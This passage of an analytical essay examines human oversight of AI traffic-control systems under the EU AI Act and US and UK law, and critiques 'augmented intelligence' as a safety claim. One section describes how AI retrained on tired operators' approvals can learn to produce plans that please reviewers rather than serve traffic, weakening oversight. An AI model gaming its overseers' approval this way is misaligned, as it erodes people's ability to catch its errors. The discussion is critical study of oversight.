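The incident alarm is the hardest system to classify. On its website, the European Commission gives the example of AI that warns a power-grid operator of a likely outage, which it does not consider high-risk because the operator has to act on the warning, other safeguards exist, and a false warning does not cause an outage. A traffic alarm that only alerts an operator looks very similar. But under the new definition, a system qualifies if its purpose is to reduce risks to people, and that is a large part of the reason for finding broken-down cars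 quickly. The case for including the alarm would be even stronger if it set warning signs automatically, as England's radar does.

Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers, so a bus-holding adviser designed to score drivers on how often they follow its advice could be high-risk under the employment rules.

### Why a city's signals may still be outside the Act

The Act applies only to AI, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A neural network clearly does this, but SCATS mostly applies formulas and settings chosen by engineers, so its status is less certain. The Omnibus includes expert systems and optimisation in its list of AI types, which makes it harder to argue that older traffic software is merely rule-based and so not AI.

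For the rules to apply under the Commission's draft, the system's user must also be a road authority or traffic-systems operator that its national government has identified as a critical entity, an organisation that provides essential services. Two cities could therefore run identical controllers and have different duties. The draft does not require a critical entity to reveal its status, even to its software supplier, so residents may be unable to find out whether the rules apply on their street.

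Separate legislation covers railways, so the Act's oversight articles do not apply directly to automatic route setting. Future rail rules must still take those articles into account.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

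Many traffic systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market by December 2027 is normally exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. The grace period also covers new units of an unchanged older model, so a city could install such a controller in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

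Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on suppliers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

One duty already applies to all four systems, if they count as AI. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they use the system. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and employers do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

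### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce its list of what the overseer must be able to do. For adaptive signals, it would mean roughly this:

- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice a fault, such as a detector that reports an empty road during a jam.
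- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing which roads a delay figure covers.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it does.
- Intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

At a junction, the safe state cannot simply be "off", so a stop button should switch the signals to their fallback timings.

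Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum veto window, no limit on junctions per operator, and no share of errors that the operator must catch. An operator could have all of these abilities and still be too busy to use them.

The clause on automation bias applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations, but the Commission's draft excludes much of the traffic software that only advises, so a person who approves diversions all day may get no protection from the clause. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since many of Morar's students missed mismatches they had been told to look for. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article from 2025, argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does not deal properly with design and context as causes of the bias.

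### What the road authority must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, here the traffic authority, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An operator who needs another agency's consent to change the signals on a diversion route may lack the authority, and one who has never put a district on a fixed plan probably lacks the training. The article does not mention time for oversight, although "support" could reasonably include having enough colleagues on duty.

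The authority must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, the authority must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator. It must report serious incidents immediately. Before using the system in the workplace, it must tell the affected staff and their representatives.

It has to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be enough to investigate most crashes, but too short to compare this winter's flood diversions with last winter's. The requirement covers only what the system records automatically, so an operator's reason for an override could be missing.

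### The United States and Britain

No U.S. federal law specifically requires human oversight of AI traffic signals. State laws on negligence and government immunity matter more, and they vary.

In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people injured in a collision in Buffalo argued that the four-second clearance interval between greens, a setting that engineers enter into a signal controller, was too short. New York's highest court ruled for the city because officials had studied the junction and nothing showed that their decision was unreasonable. It added that an authority has a continuing duty to review its plan in light of how it works in practice. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the same court upheld a verdict against the city for failing to study properly how to slow speeding drivers on a Brooklyn avenue.

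This approach protects decisions that somebody has studied. Engineers study a learned controller's limits and test results, but not each signal timing it produces, so it is unclear whether the immunity would cover those timings. A city would have a better argument if it had recorded why it chose the limits and had checked the results since.

In England, the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local traffic authorities to keep traffic moving as far as is reasonably practicable, and its definition of traffic includes pedestrians. Each authority must also appoint a traffic manager to help it meet this duty. The law does not specify how a person should supervise signal software.

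Britain also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing how public bodies use algorithms. It covers human decisions and review, the training that staff need, and how people can appeal, all of which would be useful to know about a diversion system. But the government requires these records only from central departments and some national bodies. Councils, which run most city signals outside London, can choose whether to publish them.

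### The moral crumple zone

Legal duties on an organisation don't prevent its operators from being blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, compares a person with limited control over a system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

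One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had misread the situation partly because of misleading instruments. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly in 2009 when the autopilot disconnected. These accidents show how automation spreads control among many people and machines while attention stays on whoever was closest, though a few prominent cases cannot show how common this pattern is.

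A moral crumple zone can also involve someone who did something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. American accident investigators criticised the driver, Uber's weak safety management and its failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

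### A missed veto

Suppose a storm causes several crashes, and at 5:10 p.m. the software proposes six diversions to the only operator on duty. Each will start in five minutes unless the operator vetoes it, and each takes five minutes to check. The operator checks one and approves it. At 5:15 the other five take effect unchecked, and one of them sends traffic through roadworks and blocks a fire engine.

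The log would correctly show that the operator was present, received the plan and did not press the "reject" button, but the operator had time to check only one of the six plans. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The people with more control that evening were the manager who scheduled only one operator, the officials who chose approval on timeout, and whoever failed to connect the roadworks list to the software.

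The operator could have vetoed all five unchecked plans, which would have kept the fire engine moving but also blocked any good diversions among them during a storm. If the control room's rules told operators to veto anything they could not check, an operator who ignored them would be at fault. But agencies with such a rule might as well choose "deny on timeout" instead of relying on a busy person to press a button five times.

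Blame would be fair, however, if the afternoon was quiet, there was only one plan, the roadworks warning was on the same screen, and the trained operator spent the five minutes watching a football match.

### Why somebody still has to answer

The main argument for naming a responsible person is that people otherwise have nobody to turn to. If a fire engine arrives late, the family at the burning house needs someone who must explain what happened and has the power to put it right. The control room also needs someone whose job is to find and fix the cause. When six agencies and a supplier share responsibility, each can reasonably blame the others.

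This is a good argument for naming a person, but not for naming the operator by default. A traffic manager who controls staffing and approval settings can usually do more to prevent the next failure. The operator should still explain what happened, without necessarily taking the punishment.

Blaming the operator is fair only if they had enough time to check the plan, enough information to recognise the problem, and the authority and training to stop it. If any of these was missing, responsibility shifts towards whoever could have provided it. In the storm example, the operator had the authority but not the time, and perhaps not the information.

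Operators could misuse these conditions as excuses, since almost anyone can claim to have been busy. Records can help test the claim by showing how many incidents were open, how long the warning was on the screen, and when the operator last practised. Operators should also be able to report beforehand that the workload is unmanageable, and a manager who has repeatedly ignored such reports is poorly placed to blame the operator who made them.

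Compensation need not depend on blaming an operator either. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The rules would help little if the software worked as designed and the city had chosen bad settings.

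### Residents of a diversion route

Some people affected by traffic software never face a decision they could appeal. Suppose the software diverts traffic down one residential street 100 times a year, adding 400 vehicles each time, or 40,000 a year. An operator might check every diversion and correctly conclude that each one saves time overall, without ever adding up their effect on that street.

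The AI Act offers these residents very little. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but not if the system belongs to the Annex III category that includes road traffic. Public bodies must assess how most other high-risk uses affect fundamental rights, but the Act exempts this category. Residents also cannot look up traffic systems in the EU database, because these systems are registered nationally instead.

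Residents can complain to the regulator if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the EU AI Act, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* explains. But a diversion can make a street miserable without breaking the Act. In England, residents could complain to the council and then to the local government ombudsman, who examines whether the council handled the matter properly rather than whether it picked the best route.

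*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human control of AI usually focuses on the professional who uses the system rather than the person affected. Research on recourse considers affected people, but it usually asks what they could change to get a better result, such as approval for a loan. The paper is about major life choices, not traffic, but the criticism applies here too, because the only thing a resident could change is where they live.

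The operator can protect residents from obvious mistakes, such as a diversion past a school at the end of the school day. Only people over the loop can protect them from the accumulated burden of repeated diversions, because they can count diversions by street and change the plans. A city could publish those counts, consult residents before adding their street to the library of diversions, and name an official with the power to remove a street from it.

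The council could also cap the number of diversions onto the street. If the street took at most 30 of the 100 diversions a year, traffic from the other 70 would have to use different streets or wait on the main road. Residents of those other streets and bus passengers stuck in the queue should also have a say. An operator with five minutes to approve a plan cannot settle that dispute, so the council needs to settle it before the next crash.

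## "Augmented intelligence" as a safeguard

A council deciding which streets will take diverted traffic may hear that it need not worry much about the software because it only "augments" the people in the control room. The idea of augmentation is more than sixty years old, and the researchers who proposed it wanted to help people solve harder problems. They did not offer it as a safety measure.

### Licklider and Engelbart

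Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described a future partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that comes before a decision. Part of his case for it was a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by looking up information or plotting graphs. On one occasion, it took several hours to convert six sets of measurements to a comparable form, and then a few seconds to see the answer.

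Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems in which people mainly did the work that had proved impractical to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped", and Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Bainbridge criticised the same arrangement in 1983. A control room would be a humanly extended machine if software wrote 95 of every 100 diversion plans and operators wrote the five it could not handle.

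Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines could do much thinking of military significance on their own. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Engelbart (1962) named the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* and defined it as increasing people's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. Engelbart listed four means of doing this: objects such as computers, the language and concepts people think in, their methods of working, and their training. The aim was to improve the whole system, made up of a trained person and the objects, language, and methods they use.

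In one of Engelbart's examples, an architect designs a building on a screen. The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect now understands something about the building that would have been easy to miss, and can change the design.

This definition is stricter than the way most people now use the word. Software augments an operator in Engelbart's sense when it shows why a queue is growing and which roads still have room. If it only presents a finished plan and an "accept" button, traffic may improve without the operator understanding it any better. An agency that buys new screens but cuts the training budget improves one of the four means and weakens another.

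### How the term became a reassurance

IBM revived the idea in the 2010s. In *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a company paper from September 2016, Banavar explained that IBM preferred "augmented intelligence" because it wanted to enhance human expertise rather than replicate human intelligence. Banavar also wrote that perhaps the biggest obstacle to calming people's anxiety about AI was "semantic". In Davos in 2017, Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, said more bluntly that the term AI suggested replacing people and "carries some baggage" (quoted in O'Reilly's *The True Meaning of AI*).

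If the obstacle is semantic, a company can remove it by renaming the software without changing it. Banavar's paper proposed more than a new name, calling for systems that can explain their recommendations and for testing before and after release. It also suggested that careful behaviour may be worth more than "highly confident but unreliable decision support", which means that a system can be bad even if it leaves every decision to a person.

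IBM later stated in *Cognitive Computing* that the purpose of its AI was augmentation. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* adds that people should remain responsible for decisions, and that working with AI should improve their skills instead of eroding them.

Professional bodies also took up the term. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on augmented intelligence in 2018, and HealthDay's *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) reported that the term was considered more appropriate for health care. Robeznieks writes in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* that the association uses it "deliberately", and the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines it by AI's assistive role. The association doesn't seem to think the name is a sufficient safeguard, because its 2026 survey asked doctors whether they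 were worried about losing skills. The engineering association IEEE, in *Augmented Intelligence*, uses the term for a design philosophy in which a person makes the final decision.

### The same idea in traffic control

Few people in transport use the term itself, though Petrov does in *Augmented Intelligence for transport planning*, a talk about software for planning deliveries. Many others express the idea in different words. ITS America, an association that promotes transport technology, calls AI "an enhancement and a tool" in its *AI Policy Principles* (2024). The traffic software company Rekor wants its AI to "empower human workers" (*Human + AI = The Ultimate Power Couple*). Asked whether AI would replace air traffic controllers, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that it was a tool and that "we do not replace humans" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of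 AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

Other descriptions of the same technology are quite different. ITS America's *AI Applications for Transportation Operations and Asset Management* (2026), a guide for transport agencies, expects AI to "augment and complement" the work of staff, but also describes it as retiming signals "with minimal human intervention". *From command room to smart hub*, by Egis, a road operator with 15 control centres, describes putting humans "at the heart" of safety. One of the jobs it foresees is a supervisor who monitors the AI and steps in when something complicated fails. Licklider would probably have called this arrangement a humanly extended machine.

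Some agencies and suppliers openly present automation as a way to reduce the need for staff. The Federal Highway Administration saw potential for machine learning to "supplant human work" in incident detection, signal timing and other tasks, according to AASHTO Journal's *FHWA Report Highlights Growing Connections Between AI, TSMO*. Aimsun's *Automating real-time traffic management for cost efficiency* (2024) promotes automation to British councils with shrinking budgets, noting that control centres are expensive to build and staff. Aimsun also made the simulator behind San Diego's decision support system, so a supplier can market similar software to different cities as either an aid to operators or a substitute for them.

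*Why traffic management will always need humans*, published by the traffic industry trade fair organiser Intertraffic, makes the fullest case for partnership. It accepts that software can watch more cameras than any team of people, suggest diversions and write reports in seconds. Operators would then have time for work that needs judgement, such as closing a major road, choosing which communities to protect from diverted traffic, and agreeing a plan with the police and bus companies. The article describes the future as "humans and machines working together" and suggests that the best operators may be the ones who know when not to trust the AI. It predicts that people will still look to human operators to decide what to do when something truly unexpected happens.

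### An aim, a requirement and a promise

People use "augmented intelligence" to mean at least three things, which call for different kinds of evidence.

Augmented intelligence was a research aim for Licklider and Engelbart, and in traffic management it largely still is. *Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (Katsafanas, 2025), a proposal written on behalf of an American committee on motorway operations, states that the best way to combine AI and human judgement "remains undefined". It proposes a two- to three-year project to find out which control-room decisions benefit most from each. The proposal rates the work as critical, and its listed status is "Not Funded".

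The term can also be a design requirement, as it is for IEEE and in IBM's list of best practices. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes a school of design built on it, which holds that AI should strengthen people and leave them with ultimate authority. Some researchers in this school want AI to act as a teammate, while others fear that people would lose control of a teammate more easily than of a tool. A city can check whether software meets such a design requirement, for example by testing whether an operator can cancel a plan.

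Third, suppliers and officials use the term to claim that a system is safe, usually by implication. When someone raises a concern about an automated system, the supplier or official replies that it only assists people. This addresses the concern only if assisting people makes the system safe.

### The safety claim as an argument

Written out in full, the claim needs five premises:

1. The system only advises.
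2. The person can tell good advice from bad in the time available.
3. The person is free to depart from the advice.
4. The person and the system together do better than either would alone.
5. Responsibility stays with the person.

Therefore, the system is safe to deploy.

**A system that only advises** can fairly easily be changed to act automatically. San Diego's agencies did this by changing one setting, and the system kept its name. Many traffic systems have never been only advisory, since nobody approves each change that an adaptive signal makes.

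Defenders can reply that a city could settle this point in the contract by requiring that nothing happens if the operator is silent, and that the supplier cannot change this without the city's consent. That works for diversions and other decisions that take minutes. But even pure advice affects what people consider. Ji argues that AI often exercises authority before anyone makes a decision, by defining the options and what counts as a good one. An operator who receives three diversions, ranked by vehicle delay, is free to choose among them but may never think of sending extra buses.

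Augmented intelligence as a safeguard relies on the person being able to tell good advice from bad. Most of Morar's students rejected suggestions that broke the rule they had learned, but missed those based on data from the wrong ramp. It is also unclear why operators who can reliably recognise the right plan would need software to suggest one.

Operators can catch mistakes in plans they could not have devised themselves, because checking a plan is often easier than finding one. It might take an operator 20 minutes to work out a diversion and one minute to see that it runs past a school at the end of the school day. This is a good defence of advisory software, but it only covers mistakes with visible signs. If the software predicts that a plan will cut delay by 8% and the plan actually increases delay by 2%, the operator will see no sign of the error on the screen or the cameras.

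Checking alerts also does not help operators find incidents that the system misses. According to the FHWA, an AI system in Delaware detected 69% of incidents in its project area, with detection rates of 87% on one main road and 56% on another. It did worst at night, when a crash may not slow traffic enough for the system to detect it. An operator who checked every alert would still have missed 31% of incidents, unless somebody else reported them. ITS America's guide sensibly tells agencies to have operators validate a system's output, and also to measure both false alarms and missed incidents before they start using the system.

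**The person is free to depart from the advice.** Chicago's bus drivers were clearly free to do so, and many did. In a control room, operators can have this freedom mostly in principle. Rekor advertises that its tools let managers easily see how a team is performing, which may help with training. But an operator who knows that the manager sees every rejected plan, but not the reasons, has to be fairly brave to reject one.

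Petrov gives three reasons why planners reject mathematically optimal plans: they know of constraints missing from the software, they worry about being held responsible, and they care more about their own part of the operation than the total. Rejecting the plan improves the decision in the first case, but may only protect the planner in the second. In the third, a planner who defends one depot or neighbourhood may be blocking a better plan or preventing an unfair one. The freedom to override the software is therefore worth having only if people use it well. When the software is right 90% of the time, they have to correct its wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil its right advice.

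### Are two better than one?

The claim that people and software do better together can mean that the two together outperform the person alone, or that they outperform either one alone. Suppose an operator working alone chooses an acceptable response to 80 incidents out of 100, the software alone to 90, and the two together to 85. The supplier can truthfully say that the software improved the operator's results, but the city would have done better still with the software alone.

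In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people did better on average with AI than without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

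A plausible explanation for this pattern is that people who are better at a task than the AI are probably also better at judging when the AI is right, so they take its good suggestions and drop the rest. Those who are worse at the task would often overrule good advice.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and used much weaker AI than people have today. Stronger AI does not justify the premise, because it raises the standard that the combination has to beat and makes the AI more likely to be the better party, which is when combinations used to do worse than the AI alone. It could also change how people work with AI, for instance by explaining its advice better, so the old average is a poor forecast for a new system. That average is still a good reason not to assume that the pair will do better.

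Defenders of partnership have two reasonable replies. One is that the average over 106 experiments includes many successes, and the hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* was mostly a success too. The other is that most experiments give the person and the AI the same information, while operators often know things that the software does not. What an operator learns from a police officer's phone call, for example, can improve a decision more than a better algorithm would.

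Dividing a job between people and software may also work better than having them make every decision together. On London's M25 motorway, crews need traffic to fall below a certain level before they can safely work on the road. Anna Jordan, who runs Alchera Technologies, says in Intertraffic's *Can AI fix traffic jams?* that predicting when this would happen let one project finish in five nights instead of ten. The software predicted the traffic, people planned and did the work, and nobody had to approve hundreds of small decisions. This is a supplier's account of its own success, but it is a more convincing example of augmentation than having an operator click "accept" on the software's recommendations.

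For most control rooms, nobody knows whether a supervisor and software together do better than either would alone, because traffic studies rarely make that comparison. The Chicago pilots did not compare the pair with a supervisor who lacked the software, or with software that gave drivers their instructions directly. The San Diego evaluation had too few cases to measure any effect on the road.

### Responsibility and safety

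The remaining premise is that responsibility stays with the person. Intertraffic calls accountability perhaps the strongest argument for human oversight, since people expect someone to answer for decisions that affect public safety. This risks creating what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame for other people's decisions.

Even when responsibility is assigned fairly, it makes people safer only indirectly, by leading someone to check more carefully or to fix the cause of a failure afterwards. If a fire engine is delayed, requiring a named person to explain the delay does not make it arrive sooner. Responsibility is more likely to improve safety if the responsible person controls the staffing and the settings.

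Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If software alone would cause serious trouble in five of every 100 diversions, an operator alone in four, and the two together in three, then the combination is better than either. But whether three is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on those roads and whether the city could do without the system. The argument needs a sixth premise, that the remaining harm is small enough, and describing how people and software share the work can't establish that.

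The label "augmented intelligence" also doesn't specify the system's goal. Software that holds pedestrians for 90 seconds to keep cars moving can augment an operator whose manager wants cars to keep moving. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals, and in traffic management they do, but the operator at the screen usually works toward goals that engineers and officials set months earlier.

The other question is whom the software helps. It might help an operator understand the traffic, a manager monitor the operator, or an agency move more vehicles. None of these gives a resident of the diversion route any new ability. Ji would ask whether the people subject to a professional's judgement can understand it, question it and help to change it. A city could meet all of the professional's needs without helping residents do any of this.

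### Green's objections to oversight rules

Governments make the same unsupported assumption in their policies, that having a person present makes a system safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee public bodies' algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person be able to overrule the machine, and some asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

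Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. They tend to defer to bad advice or overrule good advice, and explanations of the software's reasoning have not reliably helped. The second is that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the person as the safeguard. The requirement then provides false reassurance and shifts attention from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employee who uses it. On this view, ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because the algorithm might never have been adopted without the oversight requirement.

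Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. Before using an algorithm for a decision, a public body would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse approval.

Much of the evidence behind Green's argument concerns judgements about individuals, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Nobody can check such a prediction at the time, but a traffic operator can often see on camera that a diversion is blocked. Green's pessimism about what people can do is therefore too sweeping for some traffic decisions, though it fits forecasts quite well.

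A stronger worry about the proposal is that it tests only the new system. A city might spend two years proving that its operators can supervise adaptive signals, while an old fixed-time plan, which nobody has reviewed since a hospital opened nearby, delays ambulances. This is a reason to assess the old system by the same standard, and to allow small, reversible trials while the evidence comes in. The city and its supplier should still produce that evidence, because they have the data and residents do not.

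### Oversight that wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising AI gradually damages the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"), so an operator who passes every test in January may not pass in December. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little direction and produce plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than people can read them. People get tired of approving and stop looking closely, and because they do less of the underlying work, they become worse at recognising mistakes in it.

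This extends Bainbridge's argument and adds a further problem. Suppliers often use people's reactions to improve their AI. Tired operators tend to approve plans that are short, confidently worded and easy to skim. If a supplier treats those approvals as proof of quality and retrains the software on them, it will learn to produce more plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good for traffic. The operators then have even less to make them stop and think.

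This loop is a hypothesis when applied to traffic management. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers' accounts of supervising coding agents and from experiments on tasks such as essay writing. A fairly simple precaution is to judge plans by what happened on the road rather than by how many of them operators accepted.

The paper also answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a plan they have not followed. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They may help, but reading them takes attention that people are already short of, and a wrong explanation can make people more confident in a wrong plan.

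Some people think that oversight will become unnecessary as AI gets better at doing what people want. The paper argues that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that AI trained on people's preferences can learn to please tired reviewers. The objection is stronger for traffic than this reply suggests. Cities stopped having people approve individual signal changes decades ago, and conflict monitors and minimum green times do more to keep those changes safe than a tired operator would. But those protections cover a narrow, well-understood task, and nobody has an equivalent of the conflict monitor for diversion plans.

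Proposed remedies include having people record their own decision before they see the AI's, having them practise regularly without AI, rotating them between tasks, and planting errors. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Recording a decision first is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it did not change accuracy in Morar's ramp-metering experiment. Organisations can also separate roles so that the person who approves a plan gains nothing from approving it.

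Another suggestion is to monitor how long operators take to review each plan. Suppose an operator spent 90 seconds on each plan in March and 20 seconds in September, and approved 97% of them in both months. The operator may have become quicker with practice or may have stopped reading. Checking whether the operator still catches planted errors could show which. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate staff. If they did, operators might learn to wait before approving a plan, whether or not they had read it.

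### What the defenders get right

This doesn't refute the view that traffic control rooms need people. Intertraffic's examples of difficult shifts include a burst water main that floods a junction during the school run, a power cut that knocks out dozens of signals, and a trailer full of pigs overturning on a main road. Software may have little data on such events, but a person can call those involved, such as the pig farmer. The right response also depends on facts that change by the minute.

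Operators also have real local knowledge. *Operator Support in Traffic Management* describes how they add context, common sense and rules of thumb to the numbers when they look for problems. Its researchers then built some of this knowledge into an expert system and tested it. Part of what operators know can therefore go into software, once somebody asks them for it. If a veteran operator knows that a certain diversion should never run at school collection time, the city should add that to the rules immediately, because the veteran may be away when it matters. People are still needed to notice what nobody has written down yet, and there will always be some knowledge of that kind.

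Coordination between agencies is perhaps the strongest argument for augmented intelligence. A diversion may need the consent of a neighbouring city, a bus company and the police, and each may have a good reason to refuse. Software can send all three the same message, but an operator who has worked with a reluctant police commander for ten years and earned their trust can more easily persuade them than software can. Somebody also has to renegotiate by phone when the agreement breaks down during an incident.

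Public trust is a weaker argument for safety, although it matters for other reasons. Intertraffic may well be right that drivers are more patient when a person explains a delay sympathetically, but a bad decision can also be explained sympathetically. Christopher Kettell of the British transport research company TRL prefers to speak of "confidence" in AI and to reserve "trust" for colleagues. The distinction is useful because confidence can rest on a measured record of performance.

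The partnership view also creates a training problem. Intertraffic describes the ideal operator as someone who, over 16 years, may have got a situation wrong the first time and right the next three times. It also supports using software to take over routine tasks. Operators learn the network partly by doing those tasks, so a city that automates them needs another way to train operators like Mark and Ellen.

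Staff cuts are the other threat. The article notes that an agency short of money may be tempted to replace the people who watch cameras. The benefits of partnership depend on operators using the time they save to handle difficult incidents. If the city instead uses the time saved to cut a night-shift post, the remaining operator has more to supervise and no colleague to consult.

### What would count as evidence

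The "augmented intelligence" label could become useful if a city had to justify using it. For each part of the safety argument, the city could measure or publish something relevant.

| Claim | What the city would have to show |
|---|---|
| The software only advises | What happens to each device if nobody answers, and every change to that setting |
| Operators can tell good advice from bad | The share of planted errors they catch, in busy periods as well as quiet ones |
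| Operators are free to depart from it | How long an override takes, how often it reaches the street, and what managers do about it |
| Together they do better | Results on the same incidents for operators alone, software alone and both together |
| Somebody is responsible | The name of an official who controls staffing and settings, and what that person has fixed |
| The remaining harm is acceptable | A limit set in advance, with results for pedestrians and diversion routes as well as drivers |

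Cities are least likely to have a comparison of operators alone, software alone and the two together. They could get one by replaying recorded incidents in a simulator and having experienced staff from another city judge the responses without knowing who or what produced them. Operators would need to work at normal speed, with phones ringing, and different operators should handle each incident with and without the software so that nobody has seen it before.

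Suppose the city replays 200 incidents. The software alone responds acceptably to 170, operators alone to 160, and the two together to 178. The operators correct 14 of the software's bad plans and spoil six good ones, a net gain of eight. If corrections and mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the result only suggests that adding operators helps. With 800 incidents and the same proportions, there would be 56 corrections and 24 mistakes, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

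The city should also look at which incidents changed. Fourteen corrections that each saved drivers two minutes would not make up for six mistakes that blocked a hospital entrance. If nearly all the corrections involved roadworks, the city might do better to connect the software to the roadworks list and let operators focus on other work.

A replay cannot show how alert operators are on an ordinary night, so the city would also need live records, including reports from people on the diversion routes. It could repeat the test every year, with the software switched off for some of the incidents, to see whether operators are losing their skills. The results would hold only for the staffing, software version and approval settings used in the test. A city that later halved the night shift, or let plans go ahead when nobody answered, would have to test again before it could cite "augmented intelligence"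 as a safeguard.
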